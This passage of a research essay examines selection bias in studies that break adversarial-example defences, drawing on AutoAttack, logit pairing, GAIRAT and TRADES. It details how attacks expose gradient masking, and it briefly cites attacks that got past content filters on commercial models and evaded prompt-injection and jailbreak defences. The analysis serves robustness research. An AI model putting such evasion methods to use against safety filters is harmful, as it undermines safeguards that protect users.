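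The corresponding assumption for defences is that conventional ones break no more often than unusual ones. This lowers the upper limit from 98% to 90%, the study's own break rate, but leaves the lower limit at 18%. To lower the upper limit further, researchers need evidence about conventional defences. For example, showing that at most half of them break would lower the upper limit to 58%.

These limits depend on every test result being correct. Manski and Molinari treated positive COVID-19 tests as reliable but allowed for false negatives. Attacks on defences are similar, because a working attack shows that a defence can fail, but a failed attack may only have been too weak. If a better attack might break the two unusual defences that survived, the upper limit rises to 100%, even with the assumption about conventional defences.

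For real defences, the data allow an even wider range of break rates. Carlini's estimates imply at most 300 defences in one round of conference submissions. If a population of that size included the thirteen, breaking all of them would show only that the break rate lies between about 4% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the other 287.

### Papers, ideas or systems in use

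The formula needs a defined population, and "all defences" could mean at least three things: every published defence, every distinct idea for a defence, or every system that people use. A selection can be badly biased for one of these populations and reasonable for another.

Choosing one defence per idea is the right rule for estimating how many ideas fail. Suppose the 80 conventional defences in the example are variants of just two ideas, while each of the 20 unusual ones has its own idea, making 22 ideas in total. If researchers picked one defence at random for each idea, they would expect 0.2 breaks among the conventional ideas and 18 among the unusual ones, or 83% overall. The study's 82% is therefore almost exactly right for ideas, though it is 56 points too high for published defences.

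Ideas are hard to count. Dividing the same 80 defences into 20 ideas would give 40 ideas in total and an expected break rate of 50%, while counting every variant as a separate idea would bring the rate back to 26%. How finely to divide them depends partly on whether an attack on one variant works on the others, which experiments have to test.

Even counting published defences requires choosing a unit. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and broke all ten, so the break rate is 100% whether one counts detectors or papers. But the choice changes how much weight their results carry when someone combines them with those of other studies. They make up 10 of the 32 results when counted by detector and 7 of 29 when counted by paper.

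To estimate the share of systems in use whose defence is broken, each defence should be weighted by the number of systems it protects, with no weight for defences that nobody has deployed. If 95% of protected systems used conventional defences, the break rates in the example would give a share of 14%. Attack studies provide little information about systems in use because they select defences from the research literature.

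Researchers can instead test deployed systems directly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes hundreds of attacks on commercial models that edit images or answer questions about them. Attacks meant to disguise people's identities or get round filters for explicit content had success rates of 22% to 100% across six models. The attackers had no access to the models' weights or architecture, so they could not tell which defences failed, if the models had any. The danger to users is still clear without a break rate for published defences.

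### Errors with other causes

Several other problems can distort the evidence on defences, and researchers who chose their targets at random would still face them.

Failed attacks may go unpublished. Suppose researchers attack 20 defences picked at random from the 100 in the example. On average, they break 5.2 and fail on 14.8. If they publish every break but only a quarter of the failures, readers see 5.2 breaks among 8.9 results, a break rate of 58%. This bias comes from which results were published, not from which defences were attacked. In the formula, $s$ would then be the chance that a result is published.

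Researchers could also attack many defences in one project and report only those they broke. Tramèr and colleagues deny doing this in their footnote, but a team can report every result honestly and still have chosen mostly defences that were likely to break. Selecting defences by date or conference protects better against both problems, because anyone can check the list of papers for omissions.

Tramèr and colleagues also criticise earlier attack papers for showing only the final, successful attack on each defence. Omitting the failed attempts makes the defences look easier to break than they were, but it does not change the share of defences broken, because those attacks did eventually succeed.

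Defence papers often err in the opposite direction, since developers have little to gain from breaking their own defences. In the example, if every developer published a claim that their defence worked, the estimated break rate would be 0% from the defence papers and 82% from the attack study, while the true rate is 26%. Exaggerated claims can also raise the break rate itself if "broken" means a large fall from the claimed accuracy.

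### How later papers cite the counts

Researchers still cite the three counts as a general record of how defences fare. An appendix to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) lists the ten detectors, the seven of nine ICLR defences and the thirteen later ones as evidence of a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It omits that the thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, although Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one that evaluated those thirteen defences.

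The next paragraph of the appendix makes an exception for adversarial training, so a reader who gets that far will not conclude that every defence fails. The main text is blunter and says that adaptive attacks quickly break proposed defences or that the defences cover only a narrow set of attacks. It leaves the details to the appendix.

The appendix also describes all seven ICLR defences as circumvented, whereas Athalye and colleagues reported circumventing six completely and one partially. Their "seven of nine" counts defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, which is not quite a break rate. The partially circumvented defence kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, while cascade adversarial training, one of the two that did not obfuscate gradients, kept only 15% on CIFAR-10. Under the rule that a defence breaks when its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy, the partially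 circumvented defence would pass and cascade adversarial training would almost certainly fail. The count would still be seven of nine, but it would include cascade adversarial training instead of the partially circumvented defence.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on language models that look up documents before answering, cites the same three studies and calls failure under adaptive attack "the dominant historical finding" in adversarial machine learning. It concludes that defences should be tested against attackers who know how they work. Selection bias does little to weaken this advice, because a few defences that passed standard tests and then failed adaptive ones are enough to justify it.

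*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a much broader claim about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. As evidence, it cites one study that bypassed eight published defences against such attacks and another that had success rates above 90% against twelve defences meant to stop users from getting round a model's safety rules. It concludes that "any single-mechanism defense can be systematically evaded" by an attacker with access to the model's gradients or decision boundary. Results on twenty defences cannot establish this for every defence, even if researchers chose them at random. The claim needs a separate argument about why a single mechanism must fail.

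The attack researchers mostly claimed less. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial examples were harder to detect than researchers had thought. They also wrote that they had broken all existing detection methods, but this was a claim about a small, new field. They distinguished degrees of failure, which a count of ten out of ten leaves out. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets.

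Athalye and colleagues presented their work as a case study of one conference. Tramèr and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether each defence's original evaluation had been adequate. They said they were not claiming that the techniques had no merit, and they thought some versions might well improve robustness.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" generalises about evaluations, stating that "typical adaptive evaluations are incomplete". This claim also relies on the thirteen selected defences, so it is open to the same objection about selection bias. Developers may find it easier to evaluate a conventional defence properly, because standard attacks already suit it, so a sample with few conventional defences could make evaluations in general look worse than they are.

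Carlini was similarly careful to write that the team could break all the defences "we selected", and he admitted that he could not answer the question in his blog post's title, whether defences were improving. But he was less careful when he wrote that in almost all cases developers were still not attacking their defences correctly. That may be true, but the team could not establish it for hundreds of other defences by testing thirteen it had selected.

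## Results when conventional and unusual defences face the same attack

Several studies attacked both conventional and unusual defences, so their results offer a test of the premise that unusual ones break more often.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested relied on obfuscated gradients, and only the two forms of adversarial training withstood the attacks. The table shows the accuracy each defence kept under attack when used alone. ImageNet is a large set of photographs sorted into a thousand classes.

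| Defence | Mechanism | Test images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Input encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detector | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Preprocessing | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Purification | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
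| Defense-GAN | Purification | MNIST | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The claims for cascade adversarial training held up only because its developers had claimed little robustness. They had run a strong attack themselves and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, about half the usual limit. Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% accuracy at the same 0.015 limit.

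The two adversarially trained models faced only ordinary gradient attacks, while some other defences faced more elaborate ones. Comparing adversarial training with and without an extra defence is fairer, because only the extra defence changes. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier, and thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

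In his slides covering these results, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini named adversarial training as the first class of effective defences and left a blank line for the second.

### AutoAttack on 49 models

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models. The suite's two versions of PGD correct two common faults in robustness tests, a badly chosen step size and an unsuitable loss.

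Ordinary PGD uses one fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that choice. AutoAttack's version starts with steps twice as large as the limit on changes, to explore the permitted changes, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far, using the smaller steps to refine it.

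The usual loss, cross-entropy, fails when a model is extremely confident, because its gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this by multiplying all of the model's output scores by a large constant, which does not change a single prediction. Croce and Hein therefore gave one version of PGD a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$L=\frac{m-s}{t_1-t_3}$$

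Here $s$ is the model's score for the correct class, $m$ is its highest score for any other class, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss is positive when another class outscores the correct one. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the loss, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

The full AutoAttack suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and 30 points for 8 of those. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the reported one, which the model's developers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation.

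### Sorting models by training method

Croce and Hein attacked 25 of these models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy was lower than claimed by a mean of 11.5 points and a median of 4.0. The mean is much higher because nine models lost more than 10 points each and together account for 83% of the total loss.

It would be circular to call those nine models unusual because they fell and then conclude that unusual defences fall further. Classing a loss as unusual when standard attacks stop working properly on the resulting model has the same problem, since it also depends on how the attacks turned out. The sorting below uses only what the developers changed in training.

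| Training method | Models |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a change to data, speed or duration | Mądry and colleagues' method; a model from the *Robustness* software library; early stopping; "fast", "free" and "you only propagate once" training; two methods using extra unlabelled images; pre-training |
| Adversarial training with a new loss or a new way of making adversarial examples | Latent-layer training; metric learning; a replacement for the usual softmax loss; margin maximisation; a learned generator of attacks; feature scattering; adversarial interpolation; sensible adversarial learning; two models from bilateral adversarial training |
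| A new loss or penalty without adversarial training | Local linearisation; two models with curvature regularisation; restricted hidden features; Jacobian regularisation; the same replacement for softmax loss |

All 25 classifiers are deterministic and have no detector or purifier, so they are conventional by design. Croce and Hein tested randomised models separately, averaging 20 gradients at each step to account for the randomness. Six of the results for randomised models are also for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and they represent the unusual defences in this comparison.

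| Group | Models | Mean fall | Median fall | Fell by over 10 points | Below half of clean accuracy | Below 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, changed data, speed or duration | 9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, new loss or examples | 10 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| New loss or penalty only | 6 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| All 25 deterministic models | 25 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
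| Randomised models | 6 | 23.3 | 24.6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The randomised models did worse on average by every measure, which supports the premise, but the six models come from only three papers. One is an ensemble of networks, which fell by just 5.9 points. Two are versions of ME-Net, and three are settings of JEM, a classifier that also models how likely an image is. JEM's developers had published only plots for these limits, so Croce and Hein had to estimate its claimed figures.

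The conventional models also broke more often than the 10% assumed in the earlier invented example. If the true rates were those in the table, the study in that example would overstate the break rate by 22 to 33 percentage points rather than 56, depending on the definition of "broken". Three unusual papers are too few to establish the true figure, but selection bias can be substantial even when it is smaller than 56 points.

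The adversarially trained models also differ greatly among themselves. The 19 have a mean fall of 10.7 points, not far below the 14.0 for models with only a new loss or penalty. Four methods that look conventional account for most of it:

| Method | Claimed robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
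| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |

An attack researcher who selected one defence per idea could easily have skipped all four defences as variants of adversarial training. Their developers had claimed far more robustness than Mądry and colleagues' method provides, but every model turned out to be less robust than that method. The new loss exposed most of each drop in measured robustness, which PGD with cross-entropy alone would have missed.

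Adversarial training would look much safer without these five models, because its mean fall would drop from 10.7 to 3.9 points. But removing them would again select the group by its results. A narrower definition of adversarial training could justify leaving them out, but only if someone set it before seeing the results.

Separating changes to data or speed from changes to the loss or examples carries a similar risk. This split is based only on training, but other splits are also reasonable, and someone who knew the results could pick the one that gives the neatest pattern. Some methods are also hard to place, such as restricting hidden features, which developers can combine with adversarial training. Moving the model that uses this method from the third group to the second raises the second group's mean fall to 18.8 points and lowers the third's to 10.4.

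Croce and Hein's results on other datasets and limits are a partial check. Models that changed only the data, speed or duration of training still fell by less than 10 points, although one trained with early stopping on CIFAR-100 fell by 9.15. Some methods with new loss functions also had small falls, so a new loss function doesn't reliably predict a large one. TRADES fell by 3.35 points on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, and margin maximisation fell by only 0.09 under a different measure of distance.

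### How the definition of "broken" changes the rate

Of the 25 deterministic models, 36% are broken if "broken" means that accuracy falls by more than 10 points, 52% if it means that accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy, and 12% if it means that accuracy falls below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

The first two definitions disagree on six models. The adversarially trained model with a replacement for softmax loss fell by 11.52 points but stayed above half of its clean accuracy. The five others fell by less than 6 points but ended below half of theirs. Six of the 13 models that fail the half-of-clean rule would have failed it on their developers' own figures, before Croce and Hein attacked them. For example, one of the two curvature models had a claimed robust accuracy of 36.3%, which is less than half of its clean accuracy of 80.41%.

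The groups differ most under the strictest definition of failure, accuracy below 10%. None of the 19 adversarially trained models fell below that level under AutoAttack, but half of the models with only a new loss or penalty did, as did half of the randomised ones. Adversarial training thus seems to protect against total failure even when the developers greatly overstated its benefit.

Carlini, crediting David Evans, compared the standards different fields use to call a defence broken. Cryptographers may design a cipher so that an attack succeeds with a probability of $2^{-128}$, and they consider it broken if an attacker reaches $2^{-127}$. In systems security, the corresponding figures are $2^{-32}$ and $2^{-20}$. In machine learning, a defence may let half of all attacks succeed, and it counts as broken only when all of them do. By the cryptographer's standard, nearly every model Croce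 and Hein tested would be broken, including those whose claims were almost exactly right.

Mądry and colleagues' method shows how much a result can depend on a threshold. The model that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The half-of-clean rule counts a defence as broken if its robust accuracy is below half its clean accuracy, which is 43.57% for this model, so the model passes by 0.47 points. If an attacker found adversarial examples for 48 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the rule would count the defence as broken, though the model's robustness would hardly have changed.

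Other models are much further from the threshold. The best of the 25 had a clean accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of 59.53%, so an attack would have to lower its robust accuracy by almost 15 more points to reach half its clean accuracy. No attack within the limit can succeed under this rule against one model trained on MNIST, because its developers proved that at least 93.32% of test images keep their correct label, and half of its clean accuracy is only 49.19%.

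Adding robust models to a benchmark lowers the break rate, however good the attacker is. Suppose an attacker breaks all 20 defences in a benchmark, and then 20 models are added whose true robust accuracy is above half of their clean accuracy. The break rate falls from 100% to 50%, and a better attack cannot raise it. This is a good reason for Carlini and colleagues to include few variants of adversarial training in a benchmark meant to measure attackers. But if those variants are common among published defences, the lower figure would be a more accurate estimate of how many published defences can be broken.

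### An automated search on 24 models

AutoAttack's fixed attacks may suit conventional models better than unusual ones, which would hide some of the difference between them. Yao, Bielik and colleagues tested this in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), using a tool that searches for an attack suited to each model.

The tool first tries to make the model easier to attack, by removing layers or by replacing an awkward step with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. It then tries combinations of existing attacks, settings and losses on a sample of 100 images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on more images and repeats this until one remains. It adds further attacks in the same way, choosing each for the images on which the earlier ones failed. For most models, Yao and colleagues allowed a sequence of three attacks.

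The researchers compared the results with AutoAttack's rather than with the developers' claims, so a drop in measured robustness shows how far AutoAttack had overestimated it. To keep the comparison fair, they gave AutoAttack the same kind of smooth approximation for steps with no usable gradient.

The search beat AutoAttack by at least 3 points on ten of the 24 models. Sorting the models by design gives the following result:

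| Kind of model | Models | AutoAttack too high by at least 3 points | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 7 | 0 | 36.7% to 62.8% |
| Other published models | 13 | 7 | 0.1% to 50.8% |
| Combinations built for the study | 4 | 3 | 5.2% to 60.0% |

The count of seven includes an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, which qualifies only because Yao and colleagues gave the search much more time. The count may also understate the difference between conventional and unusual defences. AutoAttack had already reduced the accuracy of eight of the 13 other published models to below 7%, and three of those were below 3%, so they could not lose another 3 points.

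The largest gap was for a detector that rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low. AutoAttack left it with 77.64% accuracy, but a sequence of eight attacks found by the tool left only 26.87%. The detector's developers had not claimed anything near AutoAttack's figure. Their own adaptive attack had already lowered accuracy to 36.9%, making it a much more informative test of this defence than AutoAttack.

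The study still compares some of the best conventional models with a mixed collection of others. Yao and colleagues took five of their seven adversarially trained models from the top of RobustBench and chose most of the study's other models for diversity. The remaining two adversarially trained models were an early one that used Mądry and colleagues' method and one that used feature scattering. The search did almost no better than AutoAttack against either, although AutoAttack had shown that feature scattering's claimed robustness was inflated.

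The four combinations avoid this problem because each adds a mechanism to a model that Yao and colleagues also tested without it. One of the leading adversarially trained models had 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 60.01% after the search. When the researchers rotated its input images at random, these fell to 49.53% and 41.99%. The rotation made the model less robust and also made AutoAttack overestimate its robustness by more.

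They also combined JEM with JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the model's output scores. The additions appeared to help under AutoAttack, whose figure rose from 5.15% to 15.27%, but the search brought it down to 5.24%. These results show more directly than the group averages that unusual mechanisms can make a standard suite overestimate robustness. The combinations are not published defences, though, so they should not count towards a break rate for the literature.

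Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the small changes on the leading adversarially trained models. These models improve the training procedure and have no new mechanism that calls for a new attack. But the search could use only the techniques the researchers had given it, and on these models it found only variations of AutoAttack's PGD. If a different kind of attack would work much better, neither the search nor AutoAttack would reveal it.

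Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, found similarly small changes on a larger set of 45 leading defences. Their method builds a suite of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that fools the model on the most additional images per step of computation. They built one suite for each of two measures of distance, using adversarially trained models ranked 49th and 14th on their respective RobustBench leaderboards. They then ran the suites unchanged on the 45 defences.

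The new suites gave the lowest known robust accuracy for 29 of the 45 models, but some improvements were tiny. For the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the new figures were only 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points below AutoAttack's. Agreement this close suggests that standard attacks can't lower the accuracy of such models much further. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be, because the new suites used many of the same attacks as AutoAttack.

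The language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) attacked both conventional and unusual defences, but awkward code stopped so many attempts that the results are weak evidence of which kind breaks more often. Putting a published attack paper in an agent's context did not significantly improve its success rate, so the obstacle was often more basic than a lack of attack ideas. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating a success as a definitive break, since they may have simplified a defence or chosen poor settings.

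### Defences missing from these samples

Access to code and trained models affects most of these comparisons. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, 42 were publicly available, 4 came directly from their developers, and the researchers retrained 3 from released code. Several developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so their defences are missing. Retraining adds uncertainty because a retrained model may be weaker than the original. Two of the three retrained models fell by more than 10 points.

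Athalye and colleagues avoided much of this problem. Only four of their nine defences had complete public code, but they reimplemented the defences and released their versions. Reimplementing defences takes more work than downloading models, which is one reason a complete sample is easier to assemble from a single conference than from the whole literature.

Missing code could bias the break rate in either direction. Developers who suspect that their defence is weak may be less willing to release its code, in which case the available defences would make defences in general look too strong. But released code also gives attackers more chances to find a flaw, so known failures may be concentrated among developers who shared their code.

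Each sample also covers only some kinds of defence. Croce and Hein's randomised models provide some evidence on unusual defences, including ones that alter the image before classifying it, such as ME-Net, but their study includes no detectors. All 45 models that Liu and colleagues tested were deterministic and came from near the top of a leaderboard. Such a sample is unlikely to include adversarially trained models with ordinary results, even if most published variants are of that kind.

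## Does breaking one conventional defence settle the others?

Attack researchers have a defensible reason for skipping most conventional defences. Carlini and colleagues argue that variants of adversarial training differ in details that matter for training but not for evaluation, so an attack on one would very probably work on the others. If they are right, researchers learn nearly as much from testing one variant as from testing fifty.

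### Running the same attack and getting the same result

These variants change only how a model learns, so an attacker can run the same program on all of them. The argument that one test is enough also assumes that the program will give much the same result on each.

This extra assumption is easy to miss because "an attack on a defence" can mean a program that runs on it or a program that defeats it. The same program usually runs on every variant, as Croce and Hein showed when they used AutoAttack with fixed settings on dozens of models, but the results may differ. Different training produces different parameters, which change how the loss responds to each pixel, and a gradient attack relies entirely on that response. If one variant scores higher than another, it may be more robust, as its developers hope, or the attack may overestimate its robustness by more.

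The argument is also about breaks, but nobody has broken the best-known defence in the family. The claims for that defence, Mądry and colleagues' method, have roughly held up, so researchers who test it and skip its variants are assuming that the variants would hold up too. This is riskier than assuming that a break carries over, because a failed attack doesn't prove that even the attacked model is robust.

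*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an agent can write a working attack, so for that purpose it is almost enough that the same program runs. A break rate for published defences also depends on the results.

### Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training

Feature scattering creates training images by pushing the model's internal features away from those of clean images, without using labels. Bilateral adversarial training alters both the images and their labels. Both methods produce ordinary classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, both lost more than 20 points of claimed robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while Mądry and colleagues' method lost 3. Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks show where the difference arose.

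| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logits ratio | PGD, logits ratio, nine targets | Random search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral training (58.6% claimed) | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training (66.9% claimed) | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

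With the usual cross-entropy loss, feature scattering looks almost 20 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' method. With the logits-ratio loss and nine targets, it looks 7 points less robust. The gradient of cross-entropy helps to explain how one loss can mislead an attack on some models and not on others:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to that class, and $y$ is the correct class. If the model is extremely confident in the correct class, every $p_i$ in the sum is close to zero and the gradient vanishes. If the model is very unsure, the wrong classes have similar probabilities, so the attack pulls the image towards all of them instead of towards the easiest one. The logits ratio avoids both problems. It avoids the second by comparing the correct class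 with the highest-scoring wrong class.

An attack aimed at the highest-scoring wrong class may still fail. The targeted version therefore tries nine wrong classes one at a time, which lowered feature scattering's accuracy by another 11.67 points but that of Mądry and colleagues' method by only 1.75. Croce and Hein had already given the untargeted version five random starts. Their figures show that feature scattering's apparent strength depended on the attacker's choice of loss and target, but not whether the method made its model too confident or too unsure. Its developers claimed 60.6%, which is close to the cross-entropy result, so their own attacks probably had the same weakness.

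A common check for gradient masking would have detected only some of these failures. Random search uses no gradients, so it should be a weaker attack than PGD on a model without masking. It was stronger than cross-entropy PGD on feature scattering and on the bilateral model with the higher claimed robustness, but not on the other bilateral model.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give a clean image and its adversarial version the same label. Logit pairing also teaches it to give them similar logits, which are the scores for each class before the model converts them to probabilities. For a batch of $m$ images, the model minimises

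$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where $J$ is the usual training loss, $f(x_i)$ and $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ are the logits for the clean and adversarial images, $L$ measures the difference between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% robust accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and had to make the model choose a particular wrong label. Adversarial training without the penalty scored 3.9%. Their attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel value by no more than 20/255. The permitted range is 32/255 wide, so an attack that randomly started near one end could not reach the other.

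Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that accuracy fell sharply when they raised the number of attack steps in the developers' evaluation code from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, they reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Plots of the loss around test images were bumpier than for an undefended model, and projected gradient descent (PGD) needed more steps but still succeeded.

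Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models the developers had released. The developers accepted the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released models also applied the classification loss only to clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of logit pairing in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, and the outcomes differed widely. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs, one released model's accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when they used larger steps, 400 steps instead of 10, and 100 random starts. The accuracy of a model that combined logit pairing with full adversarial training fell only from 25.4% to 16.5% under the same attacks. Breaking one version of logit pairing therefore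 did not show whether the other versions would also break, let alone other kinds of adversarial training.

### Geometry-aware reweighting

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from the idea that a network cannot fit every adversarial example and should concentrate on images that are easy to attack. The method, known as GAIRAT, counts the PGD steps $\kappa$ that an image withstands before the model mislabels it, up to a maximum of $K$, and weights the image's loss by

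$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

When the setting $\lambda$ is 0, an image that the model already misclassifies gets a weight of almost 1, and an image that withstands all $K$ attack steps gets a weight of almost 0. On CIFAR-10, the developers reported 53.76% robust accuracy under PGD for the model at the end of training, 7 points above ordinary adversarial training.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the model's logits by 10 before computing the attack's loss. This scaling does not change the model's prediction for any given input, but it reduced accuracy under attack to 43.89%. The same scaling made PGD weaker against ordinary adversarial training, whose lowest accuracy remained 46.73%. The geometry-aware model's apparent lead of 7 points therefore became a deficit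 of almost 3 points.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger gradients. However, this form of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so the gradient's size should matter little unless the computer rounds it to zero. The change in the gradient's direction is probably at least as important. Suppose two wrong classes have logits of 1.0 and 0.5. The gradient formula gives the first about 1.6 times the weight of the second. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that ratio to about 148, so the attack concentrates on the more promising class.

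Running PGD for 200 steps hardly affected GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps would not have exposed this problem as they did for logit pairing. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a much larger drop with AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, a fairly small network, GAIRAT's accuracy was 56.29% under PGD but 32.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.57% under AutoAttack for ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the training images weights below 0.2. Gao and colleagues argue that giving images so little weight is harmful because images that are safe from PGD are often vulnerable to other attacks.

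A GAIRAT model trained with additional images had earlier kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a good AutoAttack result for one version of a method may not carry over to another. The developers concede in the paper's conclusion that training against PGD defends well against PGD but not equally well against all existing attacks.

### TRADES with a different random seed

TRADES also penalises differences between a model's outputs for clean and adversarial images, using probabilities rather than logits. Its developers' CIFAR-10 model held up fairly well under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports repeated TRADES training runs on CIFAR-100 that differed only in the random seed, which determines details such as the starting parameters. One run had 24.41% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and 20.27% under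 AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack.

Random search alone reduced the misleading model to 12.15%, well below the PGD result, which points to gradient masking. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if random search lowered accuracy at least 8 points further than PGD did. They trained ten models for each combination of batch size (the number of images the model processes at a time) and $\beta$, the weight of the TRADES penalty:

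| $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With $\beta$ at 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.1 and none at 0.01. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where 1 of 18 runs with batches of 256 was unstable.

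Li and colleagues attribute the masking to a conflict between PGD and the penalty during training. PGD searches for changes that make the clean and adversarial outputs differ, while the penalty trains the model to keep them similar. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming robust or by making such changes hard for PGD to find. In unstable runs, the model sometimes classified adversarial training images more accurately than clean ones.

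Developers can make this worse by saving the version of the model with the highest PGD accuracy during training, since masking raises that figure. Li and colleagues instead monitored how much further the loss could rise, judging by the gradient at the point $x^k$ where the attack stopped:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes. A value near zero means that PGD has nearly finished its search. In one unstable run, this value jumped at the 102nd pass through the training data while PGD accuracy barely moved. Adding random noise to a few batches after such a jump restored normal training, and models repaired this way averaged 19.99% under AutoAttack.

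These results rule out the strictest form of the redundancy argument, because even two runs of one method with identical settings can give very different results under the same attack. But they support a more modest version, that knowing how one variant failed can help researchers choose which others to test. For example, researchers already knew that logit pairing could mask gradients, and Li and colleagues suspected TRADES because its penalty is similar.

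### Why routine testing may be enough

The best reply to these cases is that nobody needed a new kind of attack to expose them. AutoAttack exposed feature scattering, bilateral training and GAIRAT, and one of its four attacks is random search, which exposed the unstable TRADES models. Logit pairing came before AutoAttack, but 100 steps of PGD were enough to cast doubt on it, and AutoAttack's versions of PGD run as many. A researcher could find such failures with existing software and reserve adaptive attacks, which may take weeks, for unusual defences that standard attacks cannot handle.

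This is a good reason not to design a special attack for every variant, but the variants still need testing, because the failures stayed hidden until someone ran the right standard attack. The TRADES results also show that the test must cover the model someone intends to use, since AutoAttack's result on the developers' model does not apply to a new training run.

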